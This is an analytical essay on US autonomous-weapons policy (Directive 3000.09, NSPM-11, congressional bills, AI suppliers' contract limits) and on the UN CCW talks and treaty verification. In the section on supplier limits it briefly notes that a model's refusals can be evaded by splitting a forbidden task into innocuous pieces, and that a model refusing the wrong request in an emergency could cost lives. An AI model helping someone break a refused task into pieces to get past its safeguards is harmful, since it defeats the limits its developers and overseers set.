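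The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is harder to justify. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that this exemption is not restricted to sudden or massed attacks. Read literally, it would allow the Navy to put a supervised gun on a drone boat and let it select crewed vessels as targets without senior review. A mistaken shot could start a crisis, and there would be nobody aboard the drone boat to protect.

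The directive excludes some systems, including mines, unguided munitions, unarmed vehicles and cyber weapons. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them.

### Who signs, and what they must see

An autonomous weapon that isn't exempt must pass the review twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Each time, all three reviewing officials must approve it. Two of them, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, take part in both reviews. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

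| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of it | Interfaces, tactics and training have demonstrated that they can |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon, and engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards work, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
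| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Before development, the officials must also verify that the weapon will break off its attack or request instructions if it cannot complete the attack within the intended time and area. They must check that its design and planned use account for the risk to anything that is not a target. Scharre considers this check an important addition, since the main fear about autonomous weapons is that they will attack the wrong thing.

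None of these requirements includes a number. Testing must meet a standard that suits the possible consequences of an unintended attack, and the directive defines minimising failures as reducing such attacks to "acceptable levels". The officials therefore decide what is acceptable for each weapon. A team could rule out a failure rate above 1% with 300 trials without a failure, but the officials would still have to judge whether 1% is acceptable. The directive does make the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds.

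It is also unclear how often the Pentagon has used the senior review. *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) cites a congressional report that no weapon was known to have gone through it by 2019, and found no evidence that this had changed by March 2023. The Pentagon may have had few weapons that needed the review, or may have kept the reviews secret. Another reason, Kahn suggests, is that the original directive was so unclear that some leaders in the department treated the review as a barrier to building autonomous weapons at all.

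In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. Any one of the four officials who might have to sign can request the waiver, so two people can bypass a process that normally needs four to agree. The waiver clause sets no time limit and doesn't require the Pentagon to tell the public. Scharre calls it effectively an escape clause. Having one is reasonable, because an army losing a war because its drones are jammed cannot wait for two rounds of signatures. But testers have had the least time when the need is urgent, so the waiver is most likely to apply to the weapons that most need review.

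### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The 2023 revision kept the central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the definition of an autonomous weapon. Most of the changes clarified the process, but several altered its requirements.

| Subject | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time and area, and other relevant limits |
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that weapons work as expected | "Provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
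| Exempt supervised defences | On or at the crewed vehicle or base they protect | Also at a distance from it, or protecting uncrewed vehicles |
| Modified weapons | Retesting, but no explicit rule on a new senior review | New review if the software, mission, setting, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially |
| Who can request a waiver | Three officials together | Any one of four officials |
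| Legal review under a waiver | Explicitly still required | No longer mentioned in the waiver clause |

The rule on modified weapons is probably the most valuable addition, because a software update can turn an approved weapon into one that nobody has assessed. The change from "ensure" to "provide sufficient confidence" makes the wording more accurate, since no number of trials can ensure that a weapon will work. It also looks like a retreat, and Scharre calls the new wording softer.

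Moving supervised weapons away from the people they defend reduces safety. Under the Department of Defense's 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, somebody was close enough to shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. A remote operator depends on a communications link that may fail along with the weapon.

The change to the waiver has a limited effect because another paragraph of the 2023 directive still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews. A waiver therefore does not excuse them from the law, but it does remove the requirement for senior officials to verify that lawyers have completed those reviews.

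The 2023 text also drops the 2012 rule that a drone with semi-autonomous weapons must not select new targets after losing contact. This probably changes little, because a drone designed to select new targets then would have an autonomous mode and would need the senior review anyway.

### Why the directive is not a ban

Human Rights Watch called the 2012 directive the world's first moratorium on fully autonomous weapons. Kahn explains that this was a misreading. Some observers took the directive's expiry date for the end of a temporary ban, but Pentagon directives need renewal or replacement every ten years. Neither the 2012 directive nor its 2023 revision prohibits any type of weapon. Human Rights Watch later judged the revision an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

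The opposite mistake is to think the directive guarantees a human in the loop. The 2023 text does not require one, and much of it explains how to approve weapons that select and attack targets without an operator. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy. Yet in 2026 a Pentagon official told reporters that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

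If a company offered the Pentagon a drone like those in the Bakhmut test, which apparently attacked anything they detected, the directive would not forbid it. Officials would have to consider whether the design accounted for the risk to non-targets, and lawyers would have to decide whether the armed forces could use it lawfully. Both groups would probably reject it for use anywhere near civilians, but that would be their judgment, and other officials might approve it for an empty stretch of desert or request a waiver.

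### An overdue rewrite

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. No new version had appeared publicly by early December, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it, although it published both earlier versions.

The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It contains few instructions for the new directive, which must support "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command. The memorandum does not mention the standard of appropriate human judgment. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm that advises contractors, warned that the update could radically change the American approach.

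Another part of the memorandum could make the directive stricter. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. The new directive has to be consistent with that policy. Under a literal reading of this definition, a drone that nobody can contact after launch is not controllable, whereas the 2023 directive would allow it if it stayed within its limits on time and area. The Pentagon could use the words "as needed" to avoid this conclusion.

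The memorandum also requires a review of the directive every year, which CSIS says is the policy's first fixed revision cycle. Republican senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any policy on this technology is likely to be outdated within six months, which is a good argument for frequent reviews. But a weapon can take years to develop, so officials could approve its design under one set of rules and decide whether to field it under another. Frequent revision also makes it easier to change a rule when a weapon cannot meet it.

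Democratic senator Ruben Gallego fears that the rewrite will take people out of decisions to kill and so make it easier to go to war. Horowitz is less worried, because armed forces want weapons they can rely on. That is a good reason to expect them to reject a drone that hits its own side or misses its target, but a weaker reason to expect them to reject one that works well but sometimes kills civilians, since commanders are not the ones harmed.

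Nguyen and Horowitz note in their commentary on the memorandum that it makes the military chain of command, not an outside regulator, accountable for AI. The people who want the weapons therefore also write the rules, review the weapons and grant exceptions.

### A command for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon is also changing who will use these systems. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the armed forces' scattered drone efforts, as reported by Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. A four-star officer is to lead it. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a one-page memo of 30 November with these target dates:

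- 4 December 2026: guidance for the armed forces, including on career fields for robotics;
- 31 December 2026: consultation with Congress on the command's powers;
- 7 January 2027: the name of a proposed commander to President Trump;
- 1 October 2027: initial operations.

A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. The memo adds that Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not pass legislation.

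A single headquarters could help with control by training operators to one standard, collecting reports of failures from every service, and warning everyone who uses the same software when one fleet finds a fault in it. In Kuwait in 2003, nobody told the Patriot units about the false missile tracks that a battery in Jordan had already seen.

But the memo describes the command's mission as quickly building and sustaining large numbers of cheap uncrewed forces, and the published part mentions neither testing nor human judgment. The Pentagon also wants the command to have some of the buying powers of an armed service. The command could then choose weapons as well as plan their use, which makes an independent review more important. The 2023 directive would still apply, and it bars combatant commanders from modifying a weapon beyond the limits of its exemption without senior approval.

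### What Congress might require

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June. Liang reports that the draft endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but would write the directive's review process into law. That would stop the Pentagon from abolishing the review by rewriting its own policy.

The committee also tried to make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. Systems would have to allow human supervision and include a way to intervene or end an attack, a fail-safe for manual control, and enough monitoring data for the person in charge. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The bill would set criteria for testing and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

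These requirements bring the American standard closer to meaningful human control, but how close depends on whether a weapon must still allow supervision after it loses its communications link. If it must, the law would exclude most of the drones that armies want for use under jamming. If a weapon has to allow supervision only while the link works, those drones would be legal, but a person would still lose control of them when the link fails, which is when that control is hardest to replace.

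The records could be the most useful part for investigators. After the attack at Minab, outsiders could not establish whether software had proposed or ranked the school as a target, and the drones at Bakhmut left no video. A legal duty to record the basis for each target would not have prevented either attack, but it would have given investigators evidence to examine. The repository would help only if forces reported honestly, and a commander who expects blame for a near miss has a reason not to report it.

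Senator Mark Kelly contributed the phrase "ultimate human responsibility". O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe it as a way to keep people in authority over lethal force. Responsibility is different from control, though, because a commander can be responsible for an attack that nobody could have stopped. NOTUS also reports that the bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate human judgment, but does not detail what that judgment involves. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcome the Senate's efforts but argue that important gaps remain in protecting civilians.

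The draft is much clearer on nuclear weapons. It would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate one. It would not prohibit AI from helping to choose targets for nuclear weapons, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

Another provision, from Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton, would have the Pentagon study how AI affects the skills soldiers need to fight. Patriot crews lost practice because the machine handled routine cases, and the same could happen to officers who plan strikes with software.

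The House committee approved a less detailed version on 5 June. It tells the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but lets the department decide most of the specifics. This approach would avoid fixing rules in law that new technology might soon make obsolete, but it would do little to stop the department from loosening its own rules.

The bill does not appear to have become law by 30 November. The Senate's version had not reached the floor when NOTUS reported on it in the summer, and in the autumn the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards. The Senate committee's draft would also create a command for robotics and autonomous systems, but the Pentagon's memo of 30 November treated legislation for its new command as something that might never pass.

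### Anthropic's two refusals

Suppliers became part of this argument on 9 January 2026, when Hegseth ordered that AI companies working with the Pentagon accept "any lawful use" of their models. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes the three AI memoranda the department issued that day as a plan to adopt the technology at wartime speed.

Anthropic, whose model Claude the military used in Maven, refused contract changes that would have removed its bans on using its models to run fully autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models are not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions". It designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that treats a supplier as a danger to national security, and Anthropic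 sued.

The Pentagon's argument is a serious one. Voters elect the president and Congress, who answer for how the country fights, but they don't elect a software company's managers. If every supplier could choose which missions to support, commanders would have to plan around their contractors' moral objections. Trump's memorandum refers to an unbroken chain of accountability from the democratic process to the people who carry out a mission. The Pentagon official quoted by NOTUS said that responsibility for lawful use belongs to the operator and the chain of command, not to the software.

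The Pentagon's argument that suppliers should defer to the law is weaker where elected lawmakers have not yet set the limit. No American statute specifies how much human control an autonomous weapon needs. The main rule is a directive that the Pentagon wrote, can rewrite and can waive. "Any lawful use" therefore leaves the decision largely to the department, within the general law of war. The Pentagon's argument would be much stronger if Congress passed the Senate's draft.

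The government's argument for deference does not justify the supply-chain designation, because a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere. Judge Rita Lin, in California, granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction against the designation on 26 March. On 27 August, she ruled that it was unlawful and violated the company's constitutional rights. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* quotes her view that national security does not give the government "a blank check to punish" its critics. Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it feared sabotage.

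The dispute continued after the August ruling. Axios expected the government to appeal, and Anthropic was still contesting a separate designation under a different statute in the federal appeals court in Washington. The ruling protects Anthropic from punishment but does not require the Pentagon to buy on the company's terms.

Trump's memorandum gives agencies a more ordinary way to drop a company. It directs them, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with suppliers that have repeatedly acted against its policies, including their work as subcontractors. Agency heads can make exceptions for up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz report that many observers see this as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

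### The terms other companies accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February and accepted its "all lawful purposes" standard. OpenAI's published terms barred using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The company also planned to provide its models only through the cloud, not on the weapons themselves. Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly also accepted the Pentagon's standard for classified work.

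| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Military use, with two exceptions | All lawful purposes |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | No independent direction of weapons where existing rules require human control |
| Source of the limit | The company | Law and Pentagon policy |

The two companies' limits on weapons sound similar, but OpenAI's depends on a requirement for human control that hardly exists. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment, which commanders may exercise before launch, and allows weapons that then select their own targets. If the Pentagon approved such a weapon through its senior review, Anthropic's limit would still apply, while OpenAI's clause on human control would give OpenAI little basis to object.

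Supplying models only through the cloud may restrict weapons more than the clause does, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot reach a model in a data centre. But a cloud model could still choose targets before launch or direct weapons whose links are working.

### What supplier limits can secure

A refusal to supply works only if the buyer has nowhere else to go. Suppose five companies have a suitable model, and each has an 80% chance of refusing to let it run a fully autonomous weapon. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is

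1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Even if most companies would refuse, at least one is therefore more likely than not to agree. Their decisions are also unlikely to be independent, because a company that sees a competitor lose its contracts has more reason to agree. The White House memorandum directs the Pentagon to draw on many vendors. It also allows the Pentagon to adapt open-source models or build its own, which it could do without a willing supplier.

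Most autonomous weapons do not need a leading language model. The computers in the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia cost a few hundred dollars and ran software trained to recognise particular objects. A language model can help people write such software, as it did for the Russian freelancers, but the code may already be on another machine by the time the model's supplier notices.

Anthropic's two limits also don't cover the most common military use of its model. Claude's exact role in the Minab strike is unknown, but people approved the target and fired the missile, so the strike involved neither a fully autonomous weapon nor surveillance of Americans. A company that wanted to reduce the risk of such a strike would need different terms, such as a requirement that someone check each target against recent images from an independent source. It would also need to know whether the military complied,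 which is hard to verify when the work is secret.

A supplier could enforce its terms by keeping the power to switch off its model, but Trump's memorandum seeks to rule this out. No company may have the ability to disable a system the armed forces depend on, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. This is sensible for missile defence, where hundreds of people could die if a battery stopped working because of a contract dispute. But a supplier would then have to rely on the government to honour any limits in the contract.

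The memorandum is less clear about a model that refuses certain requests because of how its developers trained it. That could count as a company preventing the use of a system, or as a property of the product the Pentagon chose to buy. The distinction matters because a built-in refusal, unlike a contract term, can block a request even when the supplier cannot see what the customer is doing. Such refusals are also unreliable, since a user can divide a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces. And a model that refuses the wrong request in an emergency could get people killed.

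Supplier limits have some value despite these weaknesses. A company knows its model's faults better than most customers do, so a buyer can take its refusal as a sign that the product is not ready. Anthropic's refusal also drew public attention to a policy that few people outside the Pentagon had read, and several senators introduced bills on military AI in the months that followed. A law resulting from those bills would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model, and would still apply if Anthropic changed its mind.

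## The UN talks on autonomous weapons

An American law on autonomous weapons would bind only American forces, so rules for every army would have to come from an agreement between states. Governments have sought one mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with separate protocols for different kinds of weapons, such as blinding lasers. In 2016 its parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons, according to dig.watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The major military powers take part because nobody can outvote them. The parties last agreed on a new protocol in 2003.

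### What the experts agreed

In 2023 the parties asked the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant drafting the contents of an agreement before anyone decided whether it would be binding. The experts met for 30 days over three years and adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. A week later, their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented it to a preparatory meeting for the CCW's review conference. An automatic transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, is the fullest account of how governments saw the result.

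The experts define a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and other components that work together and can find, choose and attack a target, with loss of life, unless an operator intervenes. The definition depends on what the system can do, so a drone with an autonomous mode counts even while a pilot is steering it. The reference to loss of life may exclude a defence system that can only hit uncrewed missiles, but not a Patriot battery, which can kill aircrew.

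Earlier versions, such as the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) illustrates the difference with a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station would not have counted as part of the weapon. The chair said the new wording means the same thing. The paper questions this, because in a network of sensors, computers and launchers, the machines that find, check and hit the target may change each time. States might then have to carry out legal weapons reviews of equipment that nobody thinks of as a weapon.

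The looser wording could be useful because it might cover decision-support software that could pass targets to weapons without anyone's approval. The US directive appears to leave out decision-support software. The experts' definition would probably not cover the way Maven was used in Iran, where people approved the strikes.

The rest of the report follows what diplomats call a two-tier approach, which means prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the others. A draft from July, described in the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), was more demanding than the final text. (The ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross.)

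| Subject | Draft of July 2026 | Report of 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions | Include a ban on using systems whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires | Some remain, but Brazil says the text no longer recognises that one |
| Limits on permitted systems | Realistic testing; adequately predictable and reliable targeting; traceable and explainable operation | Measures to reduce risk throughout a system's life; people must be able to understand its use and expected effects |
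| Human control | Human judgment and control, with four sets of detailed measures | Control and human judgment, with a baseline of measures |

The report combines the campaigners' word "control" with the Americans' "judgment". Italy's delegate said that people may exercise both "directly or indirectly". If so, a commander who sets the area and type of target, launches a drone and then loses contact with it could still claim to have exercised control. That reading would settle the main dispute between the two standards largely in the Americans' favour.

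### Who weakened the text

NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) reports that The Washington Post attributed the cuts to American and Russian diplomats, citing three people familiar with the talks and documents it had reviewed. A Chinese summary of the same article, 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), adds that the diplomats made the changes on the last day, in a closed meeting with the UN cameras off. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits. The deleted passages required systems to work predictably and reliably, users to consider ethics, and people to review AI-identified targets before a strike.

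Austria's delegate confirmed that "a few delegations" had made fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not name them. The American delegate said the group had run out of time on some subjects, including when states should review a modified weapon. France listed the same gap, so that part of the explanation is credible. Lack of time does not explain the loss of wording on reliability and predictability, which Brazil said had been in every earlier version.

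Several of the deleted provisions resemble ones in the Pentagon's 2023 directive, so the US can't easily argue that they are unworkable. It more likely objects to other states having a say in what the provisions mean.

In December 2025, the text still restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships, which are military however they are used. This important limit was already gone by July.

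Treaty supporters considered what remained adequate. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called it a sufficient foundation for negotiations. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), over 70 states had said the same of the earlier drafts, up from 42 a year before. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among them.

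### The review conference of November 2026

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, then suggested a slower schedule of 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028. The total of 30 days would have equalled the time the experts had just spent on a non-binding text.

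On 29 October a General Assembly committee voted on a resolution that called for the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". 163 states voted in favour, nine abstained, and the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Such a majority would have decided the matter in most forums.

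The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026)). A clear majority still backed Schialer's plan early in the week, and a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the source for the successive drafts.

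| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments", mainly to clarify or codify existing law |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that specifies existing law and adds rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts that would presumably be a protocol; then the same without that presumption |
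| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold favours a treaty and relied partly on what delegates said about closed meetings, but other reports agree about the result. The Russian head of delegation reportedly had no instructions allowing "negotiations" of any kind. If that is true, the majority misjudged the bargaining, because it gave up the protocol and then the presumption of a protocol when Russia was objecting to the word "negotiate".

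Jurist reports that under the final mandate, the experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The states will then decide. The word "elaborate" is not necessarily weaker than "negotiate", since the General Assembly used it in 2019 for the talks that produced the UN convention against cybercrime. But the Assembly specifically called for a convention, while the CCW mandate calls only for "an instrument".

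### What each side wants

The United States prefers voluntary norms. States can revise these as the technology changes, whereas amending a treaty can take years. States may also accept more detailed commitments if failing to meet them would not break the law. The American delegate also proposed that states tell one another how they apply existing law to autonomous weapons, which would build some confidence even if the talks produced nothing else. Singapore would like binding rules eventually, but it supported the American case by pointing out that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that develop and use these weapons. However, a government can drop voluntary norms in the middle of a war. The Pentagon is also rewriting its own directive, so it is hard to know what practice the US would offer as a model.

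Russia holds that existing law is enough and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. The first claim has considerable merit, because distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to every weapon, with or without a new protocol. But existing law does not specify how closely a person must be involved in an attack. Russia also argues that autonomy could reduce the harm that weapons do, which is plausible for software that recognises a tank better than a tired gunner can.

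The September deletions are also hard to reconcile with the Russian argument that existing law is enough. The ICRC regarded the draft ban on systems with unpredictable effects as a way of applying the existing prohibition of indiscriminate attacks. A government that is content with existing law should have little trouble restating it. It might fear that others would read the new wording more strictly than the old, but that would mean governments disagree about what existing law requires.

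That disagreement is the best argument for a treaty. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations", and New Zealand wants common obligations and standards. For example, a protocol could settle whether a commander may launch a weapon that nobody can recall. Supporters of a treaty cite the drone deaths in Ukraine as a reason to hurry.

Counts of how many states support a treaty differ because they measure different things. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* includes, according to Jurist, states that are only open to negotiating one. Another count lists 130 countries in favour of a new treaty. The 163 votes in the General Assembly were for negotiations on "an instrument", which need not be binding. By all three counts, most governments want to go further than the CCW did, but none of the counts includes the United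 States or Russia.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has the most specific proposal. It would keep the ban on unpredictable systems and also prohibit autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence or that are set to target people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk killing civilians, the wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects them to spread to police forces and criminals. The remaining autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers in the morning and civilians in the afternoon. A tank is much less likely to stop being a military target between the launch and the strike.

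These rules would have prohibited both the reported attack near Bakhmut and the propane-tank software found in Zaporizhzhia. They would still allow an attack that kills a tank's crew, because the software would be targeting the tank. The rules would hurt armies like Ukraine's, which could not use autonomous drones against advancing infantry when jammers had cut off the pilots. Ukraine might reasonably ask why it should accept this limit if Russia doesn't. The Red Cross would presumably reply that the drones might also kill Russians who were trying to surrender.

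*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a release in which Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". In September its delegate had said that simply extending the old mandate would not be good enough. The outcome narrowly meets that standard, because the experts will now draft an instrument instead of elements of one, and a binding protocol is still possible. The US, Russia, China and India are also still taking part. But ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate, and Stop Killer Robots called the result the lowest common denominator.

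The Swiss are right that the consensus rule made it impossible to get a treaty mandate that week. The same rule will apply in 2028, and the new mandate gives neither Russia nor the United States a reason to change its position before then.

### What a treaty could verify

Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but two drones that look identical may differ only in a setting that determines whether a person must approve each attack. The published accounts of the talks contain little about how to check that setting. France and the United States both noted that the experts had not settled how to review modified systems, which is a closely related problem.

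Suppose a state has 10,000 drones and has put prohibited software on 100 of them. If inspectors open n drones at random, their chance of finding at least one violation is about

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is roughly 40% for 50 drones and 95% for 300. That would be a manageable amount of work if the software stayed where it was. But if 20 technicians each need ten minutes to replace the software on one drone, they can deal with all 100 in 50 minutes, long before inspectors who have given a day's notice reach the gate.

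A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a program, and it changes if the program changes. Inspectors could use one to confirm that a drone runs the version its owner registered. The owner would not have to hand over the program, which an enemy could study for ways to fool it. But inspectors could not tell from the fingerprint what the registered version does or what the owner will load later.

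Records of attacks are more promising because they concern how people used a weapon rather than what it could have done. If one operator approved 600 targets in an hour, the operator spent at most 3,600 / 600 = 6 seconds on each target on average, whatever the training manual required. A state could also deposit a digital fingerprint of each record with a neutral body soon after an attack. In a later dispute, it could produce the record and prove that nobody had altered it since the deposit. This would not catch a record that was false from the beginning. There would also be little to record if a drone lost its link and then destroyed itself. The September report is particularly weak here because the experts dropped the wording on traceability, among other things.

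If the treaty sets a standard, test evidence could show that a weapon meets it. There is a precedent in the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines, which allows no more than one in 1,000 remotely delivered anti-personnel mines to still work 120 days after an army lays them. By the rule of three, a state could demonstrate that by testing 3,000 mines and finding none that still work after 120 days. A similar limit on mistaken attacks on civilian vehicles would be much harder to test, for the same reasons as with the drone boats. But states could make their results more believable to each other by letting an outsider choose some of the test conditions.

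A software update can't remove a physical design limit. A small battery, for example, limits how long a drone can search, and an inspector can measure the battery. Hardware can also show that control is missing, as the lack of antennas did in Zaporizhzhia, but the presence of an antenna doesn't prove that anyone is using it. A ban on computers powerful enough to recognise targets wouldn't work, because cheap civilian computers are good enough.

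This suggests that the Red Cross's rules would be easier to check than the ones in the experts' report. Code like that recovered from the drones in Zaporizhzhia could prove a violation of a ban on targeting people, at least until armies encrypt it, but wreckage could not show whether a commander exercised enough judgment.

A treaty can be useful without inspections. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers has none, and armies have mostly not adopted those weapons. But blinding lasers were never very important to winning a war, and an army that believes its enemy's drones no longer need pilots will find it much harder to forgo such weapons on trust alone.

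### Talks outside the CCW

The General Assembly decides by majority and includes every UN member. It has already held consultations on autonomous weapons under resolution 79/62, and the chair of the CCW experts prepared a briefing for them (Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). Its resolutions are not binding, but it can adopt a treaty for states to join. In 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, the Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to three. Russia and China abstained, and the United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. Negotiations on autonomous weapons have at least as much support in the Assembly as that treaty did, though October's vote was for talks within the CCW.

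A group of willing states could also negotiate a treaty on their own, as others did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Both efforts followed disappointment with the CCW. Such a treaty could include the Red Cross's prohibitions in full, because the states that object would not take part in the negotiations. Those states would not be bound by it either, and neither the US nor Russia has joined the two earlier treaties. Members may leave when they feel threatened. In 2025 five European countries that border Russia gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty.

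Løvold thinks treaty supporters will now have to negotiate outside the CCW, but it isn't clear how many would. In September, South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, warned against moving the subject out of the CCW, and India opposed parallel sets of rules. Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference on a new protocol. A minority couldn't block the conference, but by custom it would probably still need consensus to adopt anything.

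Two voluntary efforts cover military AI more broadly, including the decision-support systems that a treaty on autonomous weapons would mostly leave out. One is the series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in The Hague in 2023. About 60 countries endorsed the document from the 2024 summit in Seoul, but only 35 of the roughly 85 countries at the 2026 summit in Spain endorsed its successor, and the United States and China did not. The other is a political declaration that the US launched in 2023, which covers matters such as testing, training and the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but Russia and China had not. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes a further forum on military AI that has come out of recent UN discussions.
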